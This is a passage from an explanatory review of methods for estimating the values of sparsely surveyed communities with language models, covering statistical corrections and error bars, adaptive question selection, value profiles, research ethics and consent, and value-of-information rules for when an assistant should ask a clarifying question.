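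Most of that improvement must come from the human answers, because the weights chosen for the model's predictions averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions. At a weight of 0.05, the estimate is almost the plain average of the 100 interviews. Using the interviews alone is therefore a better baseline, and compared with that, the best result was equivalent to having 14% more interviews. Giving the predictions full weight was equivalent, on average, to having about a third fewer interviews.

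The correction may not suit every subgroup. Krsteski and colleagues estimated one correction for the whole population in the diet survey and applied it to seven subgroups. The error fell for six but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. They warn that with sparse data, corrections could fit the majority and leave minorities' answers wrong. If five of the 100 interviewed people belong to a minority, a correction based on those five would have a margin of error of about 44 points on an evenly divided question. A correction based on all 100 would have a margin of about 10 points, but the interval would be centered near the majority's value.

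Two other methods combine a few real answers with simulated ones. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) extends the sample-size method by adding simulated answers that each count for less than a real one. If an interval stays valid with 200 simulated answers at a weight of 0.1, together they count as much as 20 real answers. Tan and Zrnic suggest making one interval from real answers and another from simulated ones, then reporting the overlap. If the first runs from 20% to 80% and the second from 35% to 95%, the overlap is 35% to 80%. If each interval misses the true value 5% of the time, the overlap misses it at most 10% of the time.

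### Correcting whole distributions

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, correct the percentage that a model gives to each answer rather than an average. They fit a regression that predicts human percentages from the model's. For instance, it might predict that about 40% of people will choose an option to which the model gives 60%. They then apply the same regression to the model's percentages for new questions and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

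The researchers tested 15 models on questions about public health, American opinion and values around the world. Correction brought the models closer to the human distributions in about 95% of combinations of model, dataset and prompting method, with an average gain of 16.3% on a similarity score from 0 to 100. One to ten human examples usually gave most of the benefit. Each example is a group's full distribution of answers to a question, which may rest on hundreds of interviews, rather than one person's answer.

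Much of the gain came from correcting poor simulations. Among the five main models, the similarity score rose by about 20 points when the uncorrected distribution came from only five single answers, which can hardly reproduce a population's spread, and by about 5 points when the models wrote out percentages.

The shared correction made estimates for some groups worse. When models wrote their estimates as percentages, the average score fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand and from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe, while it rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa. The prompts in this comparison did not name a region, so each model gave one distribution for all of them. The correction could only move that distribution towards what people answer on average, which brought it closer to some regions' answers and further from others'.

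The results suggest that corrections carry over between groups to some extent. When the researchers trained the regression on only five examples, average scores hardly fell, even though most groups can't have contributed an example. With prompts that named no group, the largest losses were about 1.5 points, for people in Southeast Asia, people with less than a high-school education and Black Americans, and none was statistically significant. But each group had only four to six test questions, too few to detect a modest loss. The method also improves the estimate without giving it an error bar, which would have to come from one of the other methods.

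### Borrowing errors from other groups

Huang, Wu and Wang assume that the new question and the earlier ones are random draws from the same pool and that the same population answers them all. Their guarantee is an average over such questions, so a model can satisfy it while being nearly always right overall but wrong every time on one topic, such as contraception. The method can't be used for a community with no survey results, because there are no human answers to calculate a miss rate from.

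An alternative is to use questions that other groups have answered. This assumes instead that the model's error for the new group is like a random draw from its errors for the surveyed groups. Partial pooling makes a different assumption, that groups have comparable values. The model's errors can differ between groups even if their values are similar. For example, two neighbouring communities might hold the same views on divorce, but if only one has written about them, the model's estimate may be less accurate for the other.

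Borrowed intervals will be too narrow if the model's errors are larger for the new group. Tan and Zrnic prove a limit on how far coverage can fall, which depends on how different the new case is from the earlier ones, and their method lets researchers give more weight to the most similar cases. Both help in principle, but estimating the limit would require knowing how the model errs for the new group, which nobody has measured.

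Researchers can use a few interviews to adjust a correction borrowed from comparable groups, by applying the partial pooling formula to the model's errors instead of the group's values. Suppose that in comparable groups the human share is on average 10 points below the model's, with a standard deviation of 8 points between groups. Five interviews in the new group suggest that its share is 30 points below the model's, with a standard error of about 22 points because the sample is so small. The formula gives the interviews a weight of 12%, so the correction becomes −12.4 points with a standard deviation of 7.5. This error bar is valid only if the standard deviation is also 8 points among groups that surveys miss.

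### Coverage within each group

If 100 groups each have the same number of questions, a method can cover 90% of results overall while covering 95% of them for 90 groups and only 45% for the other ten. Tan and Zrnic acknowledge that their guarantee has this limit.

Group-conditional conformal prediction aims for the right coverage in every group. In its simplest form, researchers take n questions with known results for one group and rank the sizes of the model's errors on them. The half-width of a 90% interval for the next question is the error with this rank, counting from the smallest:

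(n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up

With nine questions, the rank is nine, so the half-width is the largest error. With eight questions, the rank is still nine, but there are only eight errors, so the only interval with a guarantee is the whole scale. A 95% interval needs at least 19 questions. These minimums are lower than Tan and Zrnic's because this method ignores the direction of the errors. This method also requires the next question to resemble the earlier ones.

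An interval based on the minimum of nine questions isn't dependable, because the 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of nine that researchers might have had. Coverage for the set they actually have would typically differ from 90% by about 9 percentage points. With 99 questions, the typical difference falls to 3 points.

Multicalibration applies a similar idea to stated probabilities, and it allows groups to overlap. Of all the claims about Muslims that a model considers 70% likely, about 70% should be true, and the same should hold for claims about women and about Muslim women. Formally, for every group g and every stated probability p,

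|share of true claims about g at confidence p − p| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest error that the researchers tolerate. They search for a group and confidence level with a larger gap, shift the model's probabilities there, and search again, because the shift may have disturbed an overlapping group. If claims about Hindus at 80% confidence are true only 60% of the time, the shift is 20 points. When such claims make up 5% of the data, this lowers the average Brier score by 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. Every shift lowers the score, which can't fall below zero, so the search must end.

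The amount of data needed grows with the number of groups. Fifty separate groups and ten confidence levels make 500 combinations, so 100 known answers for each would require 50,000 in total. Overlapping groups can share answers, but if researchers have no known answers for a group, such as Druze women under 30, they cannot check or correct the model's confidence about it.

Calibration within a group can also be correct but useless. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had models score texts for qualities such as politeness, and used 1,000 human-labelled items per quality to recalibrate the models' confidence. Two standard methods often cut the expected calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but largely by giving nearly every item the same confidence, close to the overall success rate. The same could happen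 with values, as with the model that gave every country a 70% chance of majority approval.

### How many questions a check needs

Checking coverage for a single group takes more data than it might seem. If true coverage is c, the standard error of the coverage measured on n independent questions is

√(c × (1 − c) / n)

If the true coverage is 90%, the standard error of the coverage measured on 30 questions is about 5.5 percentage points. Intervals that really cover only 80% would still capture at least 27 of the 30 answers about 12% of the time. Detecting coverage of 80% instead of 90% four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 85 questions, and detecting coverage of 85% takes over 300.

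Questions about the same group are rarely independent, though. A model that overestimates a community's religiosity will probably be wrong about divorce, contraception and prayer too. If hits and misses have a correlation of only 0.1 between questions, 30 questions are as informative as about eight independent ones, and the standard error doubles to 11 points. Adding more questions then helps little, because even an unlimited number would be only as informative as ten independent ones.

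Each test question also needs enough respondents for its result to be accurate. A community with reliable answers to 85 varied questions no longer has scarce survey data, so coverage is easiest to verify for groups that already have plenty of data. Researchers could instead test 30 small communities together, with 30 questions each, which would reduce the standard error to about 2 points even with the same correlation within each community. That would be precise enough to show whether a model's error bars are generally too narrow for groups with little data, but not to identify which of the 30 communities have inaccurate error bars.

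## How can a group's values be learned from few answers?

Interviews in small communities are expensive, and a survey team may collect only a few dozen answers. How much the team learns from them depends on which questions it asks and whom it interviews. Designers of educational tests have long chosen each question based on earlier answers. Researchers now use language models to do the same with questions about opinions and values.

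### Choosing the next question

This procedure is called adaptive elicitation, and it repeats a short cycle:

1. Give each possible state of the group's values a probability.
2. For every question on the list, calculate how much its answer would reduce the uncertainty on average.
3. Ask the question with the largest expected reduction.
4. Update the probabilities with the answer and return to step 2.

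The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. If Z is what we want to know, the expected information gain of question x is

EIG(x) = H(Z) − E[H(Z after the answer to x)]

where E averages over the possible answers, weighted by how probable each one is now.

Suppose a community is either strict or relaxed about premarital sex, with equal probability. An interviewer can ask a randomly chosen member one question: either whether a health assistant may ask an unmarried woman if she is sexually active, or whether divorce is justifiable.

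| Question | Yes in a strict community | Yes in a relaxed community | Chance of "relaxed" after a yes | Chance of "relaxed" after a no | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health assistant | 10% | 70% | 88% | 25% | 0.30 bits |
| Divorce | 45% | 55% | 55% | 45% | 0.01 bits |

The health question has a 40% chance of a yes, which would leave 0.54 bits of uncertainty, while a no would leave 0.81 bits. The average weighted by probability is 0.70 bits, down from the original 1 bit, so the expected gain is 0.30 bits.

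An interviewer who always asked the question with the least predictable answer would choose the divorce question and learn almost nothing about which kind of community it is. The answer is hard to predict because members disagree in both kinds of community, and expected information gain excludes that uncertainty. If the member says no to the health question, the chance that the community is relaxed falls to 25%. Asking a second member the same question is then still the best choice, with an expected gain of 0.24 bits.

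Real communities don't fall into two types, and nobody can list every set of values they might hold. Wang and colleagues avoid the need for such a list by measuring ignorance about a person as uncertainty about the answers they haven't given yet. They trained a small Llama model on past respondents' questionnaires, with the questions in random order, to predict each answer from the ones before it. For a new respondent, the model simulates possible answers to each candidate question and calculates how much they would reduce its uncertainty about the remaining answers.

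In a test on Americans' political opinions, the model could choose among 20 questions to ask and had to predict the answers to five others. After asking four questions, it predicted 60% of the answers correctly. A model with more conventional training, which asked the questions most similar to those five, got 50%, and an untrained model that asked random questions got 41%. Most of the difference probably comes from the training, because letting the model choose among 25 questions instead of 10 raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 60.7%.

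Choosing questions well, rather than at random, improved predictions of answers that fewer than 30% of respondents gave five times as much as it improved predictions of answers in general. The model's confidence also rose as answers came in and stayed close to its accuracy, which is how a calibrated model of a little-documented group should behave. But the test used individuals from the same survey population as the training data, so it doesn't show that the model would stay calibrated for a community unlike any it had seen.

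Wang and colleagues fixed the number of questions in advance. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) added a rule that ends the interview when the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the gain expected from the first. On World Values Survey data from Britain and the United States, the system stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the benefit of having all of a person's answers. Standard adaptive testing, which stops once its estimate of the person is precise enough, kept at most 42%. But the system had learned how answers to different questions are related from 3,956 completed questionnaires. Using it in an unsurveyed community would mean assuming that answers are related in the same way there.

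### When the starting belief is wrong

The calculation of expected gain uses the model's own probabilities, so it gives a low value to questions about anything the model is wrongly sure of. Suppose a model was trained mostly on Western text and wrongly starts with a 99% probability that the community in the example is relaxed. The health question now has an expected gain of only 0.011 bits. Suppose the model could also ask whether the assistant should use formal language, and it gives equal probability to 40% and 60% of members saying yes. That question has an expected gain of 0.029 bits, so the model would ask about formality and would not correct its serious mistake about the community.

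A stopping rule can make this worse, because it relies on the same probabilities and may end the interview before any answer contradicts them.

Wang and colleagues tested question selection in a version of Twenty Questions, a game about objects rather than opinions. When an untrained model chose questions by expected information gain, its accuracy on the hardest targets was almost 15% lower than with random questions. They also proved that the chosen questions work at least as well in reality as in the model's own simulations, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the simulated answers and the true ones. For a group the model knows little about, that distance may be large, and nobody can measure it beforehand. Interviewers could guard against this by picking some questions at random, since those can reveal mistakes that aren't apparent from the model's output.

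### More questions or more people?

Most of this research is on how to learn about one person. To learn about a group, interviewers also have to decide how many members to question and how much to ask each of them.

A member's answer can differ from the group's average for a lasting reason, such as being unusually devout, or because of a passing mood or a misreading. In the partial pooling example, answers within the group had a variance of 6.25. Suppose 5 of this comes from lasting differences between members and 1.25 from momentary variation. If n randomly chosen members each answer k closely related questions, the variance of the error in the group's average is

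5/n + 1.25/(n × k)

| Answers | Error variance | Typical error on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from one member | 5.13 | 2.3 points |
| One from each of two members | 3.13 | 1.8 points |
| One from each of ten members | 0.63 | 0.8 points |

More answers from the same member reduce only the second term. Even an unlimited number would leave a variance of 5, so we would learn less about the group from them than from one answer from each of two members. Asking one member about ten topics covers more of the group's values, but all ten estimates then depend on her. If she is unusually devout, they will probably all make the group look too religious.

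Finding a willing member usually costs more than asking her another question, which is a reason to ask each member more than one. If finding a member costs 20 times as much as asking a question, then asking each member √(20 × 1.25/5), or about two, closely related questions gives the most precise result for a given budget.

In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose both which questions to ask and whom to ask. In each round, a language model picks the question with the largest total expected gain across the group. A neural network that links members to their demographic details and earlier answers sorts them into clusters of similar people. Interviewers question the person at the centre of each cluster, and the network fills in everyone else's answers before the next round. On an American election survey, the method predicted the group's answers over 12% more accurately,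 in relative terms, with only 10% of members questioned.

The method measures uncertainty about a group by adding up the uncertainty about its members, but this sum can differ from the uncertainty about the group as a whole. If groups A and B had equally many members, the sum would be about the same for both, although we know group A's split far more precisely. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) instead keeps a probability distribution over a population's aggregate preferences, updates it after each answer, and uses it to design the next question.

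Choosing the people at the centre of each cluster also makes the sample non-random, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply, and neither do the methods that correct a model's predictions with a few randomly chosen interviews. These people are typical of their clusters, so someone with rare views is unlikely to be interviewed unless there are enough clusters for her to be near the centre of one. A compromise would be to draw people at random within each cluster, with known chances of selection.

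### Describing people by their values

Another way to get more from a few answers is to infer a person's values from them, then use those values to predict the person's answers to other questions. Sorensen and colleagues do this with value profiles, which are short written descriptions such as "high tolerance for offensive language". One language model writes a profile from some of a person's ratings, and a second uses it to predict the person's other ratings. On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings used to write them. They also predicted ratings better than demographic details did, except in a survey of American political opinion.

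Sorensen and colleagues use the profiles to divide the uncertainty about a rating into two parts:

total uncertainty = part removed by knowing the person's values + part that remains

They call the first part value-epistemic and the second aleatoric. Suppose half of a community's members have strict values and half have relaxed ones, and 10% of the strict members and 70% of the relaxed members would accept the health assistant's question. A random member's answer then has 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the member's values removes 0.30 bits and leaves 0.68 (figures are rounded).

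The 0.30 here measures disagreement among the members, whereas in the earlier example it measured ignorance about which kind of community this is. A profile of one member removes the uncertainty about that person, but the group stays as divided as before.

Not all of what a profile leaves unexplained is random. People's actual ratings predicted their other ratings better than the profiles did, so the model lost some predictive information when it wrote the profiles.

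A few standard profiles may be enough for some purposes. When Sorensen and colleagues assigned each person to one of eight profiles, they predicted American political opinion and the toxicity of chatbot conversations about as well as with individual profiles. Two profiles kept 51% of the useful information for political opinion and 60% for toxicity. For hate speech and moral judgements, eight profiles kept much less. Where a few profiles are enough, interviewers could ask each member of a group just enough questions to match them to one, then estimate how common each profile is. The profiles would have to suit the group, though. Sorensen and colleagues tested only English-language profiles, and they expect worse predictions for people whose values are hard to express in ordinary language.

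Abels and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole countries. They used value-based personas, each describing one survey respondent's values in sentences, and also corrected the personas' spread. For most combinations of model and country, the personas predicted national averages better than naming the country or describing people's demographics. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, which probably have little text in the training data, so the accuracy gap between them and countries like the United Kingdom narrowed considerably.

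The details suggest that the personas' accuracy came mostly from the values. Adding the person's nationality improved value-based personas only a little, but improved demographic ones a lot. Written descriptions also worked better than lists of the respondent's raw answers, provided the wording discouraged the model from drawing further conclusions. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not make the persona conservative on everything. However, an index of whether people put self-expression ahead of economic and physical security made predictions better for Japan and Sweden but worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

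Most of the improvement came from the first few personas, after which the error levelled off. Ten answers from each member of a group of eight might therefore improve estimates on many topics. But the levelling off only means that adding people no longer changed the average much. Simulated people vary less than real ones, so their average settles early even if it is wrong. With few personas, the error also depended more on which respondents were picked. Abels and colleagues picked theirs at random from national samples, so estimates based on eight volunteers from one neighbourhood might be much less accurate.

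The method also needs survey answers from the group itself, because it builds its personas from respondents. It can get more out of a small survey, but it can't be used for a community that nobody has surveyed.

### Learning from other countries' surveys

Even when a group has no survey answers, a model can learn from surveys of other groups. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce the answer distributions of 46 countries on 150 World Values Survey questions. They tested the models on countries held out of training, including all eight African countries in their data.

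The table gives results for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in those eight countries. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a perfect match scores 1. As a check, the researchers replaced the country in each prompt with a random one.

| | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.650 | 0.589 |
| After training, random country named | 0.826 | 0.751 |
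| After training, correct country named | 0.881 | 0.783 |

Training greatly improved the predictions, but most of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The correct name accounted for only about a quarter of the gain on familiar questions and a sixth on new ones. The models had mainly learned how people around the world tend to answer, which is a useful starting point but far from knowing what Zimbabweans in particular think. The trained models also still made countries look more alike than they are. Cao and colleagues advise caution about using such simulations.

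New questions lowered the model's score more than new countries did. On familiar questions, the model scored 0.881 for the African countries held out of its training. On new questions, it scored 0.783 for those countries and 0.777 for the countries it had trained on, so holding a country out made no visible difference. If this holds more widely, a model can best estimate an unsurveyed group's answers on questions that many other groups have already answered. Interviewers with little time might then do better to ask questions that are new or specific to the community.

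None of these scores has an error bar. All the held-out countries also had national surveys of more than 1,000 people, and the original Llama model's training data may have included the results. This makes the test easier than predicting the values of a group nobody has surveyed.

### Where to send the interviewers

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, suggest using models to help decide where to hold surveys. They asked four models to predict, for 125 countries, people's estimates of the share of their compatriots who would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. These estimates are beliefs about other people, not values, so the study is only indirect evidence about how to learn a group's values from few answers.

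Local survey results can make a model's estimates more or less accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points when the prompt gave only the country's name, and by 5.4 points when it also gave the share of people who were actually willing to contribute. Llama 4 Maverick improved too, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less accurate because they relied too heavily on the added information.

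All four models made larger errors for countries with lower incomes and less internet use. Powdthavee and Geiger propose concentrating surveys where little information is available, and checking the models' estimates only occasionally where there is plenty.

New interviews reduce uncertainty most in groups with little data. In the partial pooling example, fifty interviews remove 89% of the variance in the estimate of a group's average if the group had no data, and about 5% if it already had a thousand interviews. But internet use explained only 8% to 24% of the variation in the models' errors, so it is a rough guide to where they go wrong. A survey planner who relied on it alone would miss badly estimated groups in countries with high internet use, including minorities whose views a national average hides.

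### Reaching people

All of these methods assume that interviewers can find suitable people who will answer honestly. To draw a random sample, interviewers need a sampling frame, which is a list or map that covers everyone in the group, but small minorities often don't have one. If a minority makes up 0.7% of a country, interviewers who called random numbers would have to speak to about 14,300 people to find 100 members. Searching neighbourhoods where the group is concentrated, or asking members to refer others, would take less effort. But both approaches over-represent people with close ties to the community, and members who have moved away or keep their distance may well hold different values.

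Online panels are cheaper, but they reach only people who have internet access and have signed up for paid tasks, often in English. Models also make larger errors where fewer people are online, so panels are least useful in the countries where more data is most needed. Interviews by phone or in person reach more people, though a woman who shares a phone with her family may not feel free to talk about contraception.

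Translation can introduce an error that more interviews won't reduce. If the local word for "justifiable" is closer in meaning to "legal", every respondent's answer may shift in the same direction. A second translator catches some of these mistakes by translating the questionnaire back into the original language, and trial interviews catch others. A language model could draft the translation cheaply, but its drafts are likely to be worst in languages with little text, which small groups often speak.

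People who refuse to take part or hide their views cause a similar problem, and the most informative question may also be the most sensitive. Suppose half of those who would accept the health assistant's question deny it to an interviewer. The share answering yes falls from 10% to 5% in a strict community and from 70% to 35% in a relaxed one, and the expected information gain drops from 0.30 bits to 0.11. The damage is greater if the model doesn't account for the denials. It still predicts that 70% of a relaxed community will say yes, so an actual share of 35% fits its prediction for a strict community slightly better. With enough answers, it would assign a probability of almost 1 to a relaxed community being strict.

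Answering in private, for example on paper or a tablet, might reduce such denials. Interviewers should also record refusals, and a model that chooses questions should account for how likely people are to refuse each one.

Consent should cover how people's words are used, as well as the interview itself. A woman who asks a chatbot about a late period hasn't agreed to let anyone use her messages to estimate her community's sexual values. European data protection law generally prohibits using information about religious beliefs, political opinions or sex life without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a value profile can expose values a person would rather keep private, and suggest letting people write their own profile or correct the one a model infers. In a small group, removing names offers little protection, since neighbours might recognise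 one of eight respondents from her age and occupation.

An individual's consent also can't cover everyone the result describes. An estimate of what a religious minority thinks about leaving the faith applies to members who refused to take part, and a hostile government could use it against them. Communities therefore have reason to want a say in which questions researchers ask, who keeps the answers, and whether developers may train models on them. First Nations in Canada, for example, have adopted principles that call for ownership, control, access and possession of data about their communities.

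Under community control, the leaders who negotiate with researchers may not share the views of women, young people or dissenters. Researchers could ask for the leaders' permission and still let each member decide in private whether to answer.

Some communities will decline to take part. Abels and colleagues warn against using simulated answers as a substitute for participatory research or public consultation, and the temptation to do so would be strong after a refusal. A model should instead keep the wide error bar it would use for any group with no answers.

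## When should an AI ask instead of acting?

An assistant with a wide error bar for a community may still have to reply to one of its members straight away. It can act on its best guess, or it can first ask her, ask other members or look for a survey. The choice depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after an answer has arrived instead of deciding now:

value of information = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

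An assistant should ask when the value of information, meaning how much it expects the answer to improve its decision, outweighs the downsides of asking, including the user's time and any discomfort the question causes. Decision theorists have used this rule since the 1960s. The value of information is zero if no answer would change what the assistant does, even though the expected information gain may be positive.

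### A frank message or a cautious one

Suppose a health assistant can word its advice frankly or cautiously. A frank message is worth +10 if the community accepts frankness and −30 if it doesn't, because it might shame the user or drive her away. A cautious message is worth +4 either way. Asking first subtracts 2, and we assume for now that the answer reveals whether the community accepts frankness.

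| | 95% chance that the community accepts frankness | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Send the frank message | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Send the cautious message | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Decide after the answer | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| Value of information | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Decide after the answer, minus the cost of asking | 7.7 | 6.2 |

At 95%, the frank message has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8. If the assistant knew the answer, it would be frank 95% of the time and cautious otherwise, for an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7. Knowing the answer adds 1.7, which is less than the value lost by asking, so the assistant should act. At 70%, the cautious message is the best option without asking, and knowing the answer adds 4.2, so the assistant should ask.

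Now suppose the correct probability is 70%, but the assistant is 95% sure. It sends the frank message without asking and expects to gain 8. The message yields −2 on average, whereas asking first would have yielded 6.2. Overconfidence leads the assistant to choose the wrong message and keeps it from seeing that it should ask, which would have corrected the mistake. This is realistic because models' confidence usually doesn't fall enough where they know less.

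The opposite mistake does little harm. If the true figure is 95% and the assistant puts it at 70%, it asks an unnecessary question and gets 7.7 instead of 8.

With these payoffs, asking is worthwhile at any calibrated probability between about 33% and 94%. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify asking, because below 33% the answer is so unlikely to change the message that the assistant should just be cautious.

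The payoffs are also guesses, because how badly a frank message would hurt depends on the community's values, and a model that has read little about the community may underestimate the harm. If the harm is −100 instead of −30, the answer is worth 5.2 even at 95%, so the assistant should ask after all.

### Whom to ask

The same 70% could describe a community known to be divided or one that nobody has studied. If good surveys show that 70% of members accept frankness and 30% don't, the assistant knows the community well but not which view this user holds. It should ask the person affected, whose answer is worth the full 4.2, and ask the next user as well.

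If nobody has surveyed the community, the 70% may instead reflect the assistant's uncertainty about whether the community as a whole accepts frankness. Suppose the assistant has to word an announcement for everyone, with the same payoffs. In an accepting community, 90% of members would say frankness is fine, compared with 30% in a non-accepting one. A yes from one randomly chosen member raises the 70% to 88%, and a no lowers it to 25%. That answer is worth 0.7, which is less than what the assistant loses by asking.

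Answers from five members add 3.5 to the value of each announcement they guide, but asking subtracts 2 per member, or 10 in total. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the answers guide three or more announcements. Using an existing survey would probably subtract less, so the assistant should look for one first.

One user's answer settles the question for her, but not for other members of her group. After one member says yes, the next has only a little over an 80% chance of feeling the same way, which is within the range where the assistant should ask. The real chance may be lower, because people who write to a health chatbot are not a random sample of their community.

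A good survey can also make individual questions unnecessary. If it found that 97% of members accept frankness, or that only 20% do, the burden of asking each user would outweigh the benefit.

### Tests of the rule

Researchers have tested the rule on uncertainty about a single user or task, not about the values of little-documented groups. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decide when to ask in four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online. The model assigns a probability to each possible intention or diagnosis, predicts the replies to each candidate question, and estimates how much they would improve its final choice on average. It asks the question with the largest estimated gain if that gain outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

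The usual alternative to the value-of-information method is a confidence threshold, where a model keeps asking until it is, say, 90% sure. A threshold doesn't account for the stakes. In the experiment, correctly diagnosing a disease was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal. With the same penalty per question, the value-of-information method kept asking about diseases for several rounds after the threshold method stopped.

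The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed animals and diseases, when each question reduced the score by 0.05, it scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. But it fell behind at the two highest penalties. At 0.20 per question it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked would have scored 0, so it presumably overestimated how much its questions would help. The method also relies on the models' probabilities, which were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

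*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to personal preferences, which are closer to values. In its method, REVOIR, a language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then compares the expected results of asking and of acting. In a simulated kitchen, it prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first.

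REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. But without example profiles it satisfied only 50% to 52%, about the same as always asking, though with far fewer questions. So part of its success came from information about other users, the kind a model lacks for a group with little training data. The users were also simulated and answered according to their true preferences, whereas real people may be embarrassed to do so or may not know what they want until they see it.

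More reasoning did not lead models to ask more. On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR rarely asked for clarification when its reasoning effort was above the lowest settings. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to decide whether they need more information.

People seem to follow something like this rule. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose replies to questions such as a customer asking what drinks a bar has. When the list of drinks was long, participants who couldn't guess what the customer wanted were more likely to ask. When the list was short, being unable to guess made no clear difference to how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list every drink.

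A second experiment, with 120 people, used instructions such as fetching a pot from a cabinet. Going from one possible cabinet to two raised the rated likelihood of asking by about 20 points out of 100, but a third cabinet added nothing. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues model the choice with expected regret, the average loss from acting now instead of with full knowledge (4.2 in the health example). They recruited native English speakers in the United States and Britain for the first experiment, so it doesn't show how often people elsewhere would ask, or would want an assistant to ask.

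### Asking early and searching first

An answer loses value once an assistant has built its work on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one necessary piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. They ran over 6,000 trials with four models. Their starting point was a simple limit:

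value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depended on it)

If half the work on a health campaign depended on a guess about frankness, the answer worth 4.2 at the start would be worth at most 2.1.

The results depended on what information was missing. On one set of tasks, models that never learned the goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Learning it after 10% of the work raised this to 78%, almost as high as knowing it from the start. Learning it after 30% gave 50%, and after 70% it no longer helped. Learning which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through the work. Some kinds of information were tested on as few as five combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

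A community's values probably work more like a goal than a data source, because they affect what an assistant should try to do from the first step. But models don't ask early. In 300 sessions where they were free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude 50%.

Sometimes an assistant can find the answer without disturbing anyone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several AI agents that share one busy person. Each agent can search existing records, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and each search finds it with probability a when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

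p × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − a)^k)

Suppose a search has a 50% chance (a) of finding the answer if the available sources contain it. For a well-documented group, where the chance that they contain it (p) is 90%, the first search has a 45% chance of success and, if it fails, the second has a 41% chance. For a little-documented group with p at 10%, the chances are 5% and under 3%. An assistant should therefore stop searching and ask people sooner for the little-documented group.

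Wang, Liu and Wang propose a coordination method whose average cost in 864 synthetic cases was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The method does better partly because agents can ask early, keep working while they wait, and withdraw a question if a search finds the answer first. The model assumes that anything a search finds is correct, which is doubtful for values. An assistant could find a confident web page written by outsiders, stop searching, and get a group's values wrong.

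### Who bears the cost of questions?

The people an assistant knows least about would have to answer the most questions. If its calibrated confidence is 95% for a majority user and 70% for a minority user, only the minority user has to answer a question, which lowers her result by 2, and this may happen in every conversation. She is still better off than if the assistant had guessed, but her expected result is 6.2, while the majority user's is 8 without answering anything.

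Developers can take on some of this burden by paying community members for interviews and using their answers to help later users. An assistant could also remember a user's preference, with her consent, so she only has to state it once. This is risky if she shares her phone with her family.

A question can also do the harm it was meant to prevent. Asking an unmarried woman whether she is sexually active may offend her as much as frank advice would. Suppose the question does 2 units of harm in a community that accepts frankness and 10 in one that doesn't. If there is a 70% chance that her community accepts frankness, the expected harm is 4.4. This outweighs the benefit of knowing the answer, so the assistant should send the cautious message without asking. It would usually do better to ask whether she wants general or detailed advice, which reveals less and is easier to answer. Dong and colleagues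 add that users should be free to decline a question, and that designers should collect as little sensitive information as possible.

Another objection, that no user can speak for her community, applies when an assistant asks what "people like her" think, since her reply describes the people she knows, or when it uses her answer to decide how to treat others. It doesn't apply when the assistant asks what she herself wants. Asking several unrelated members reduces the problem, but some of it remains if they all come from the same online panel.

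### Confidence thresholds can widen gaps

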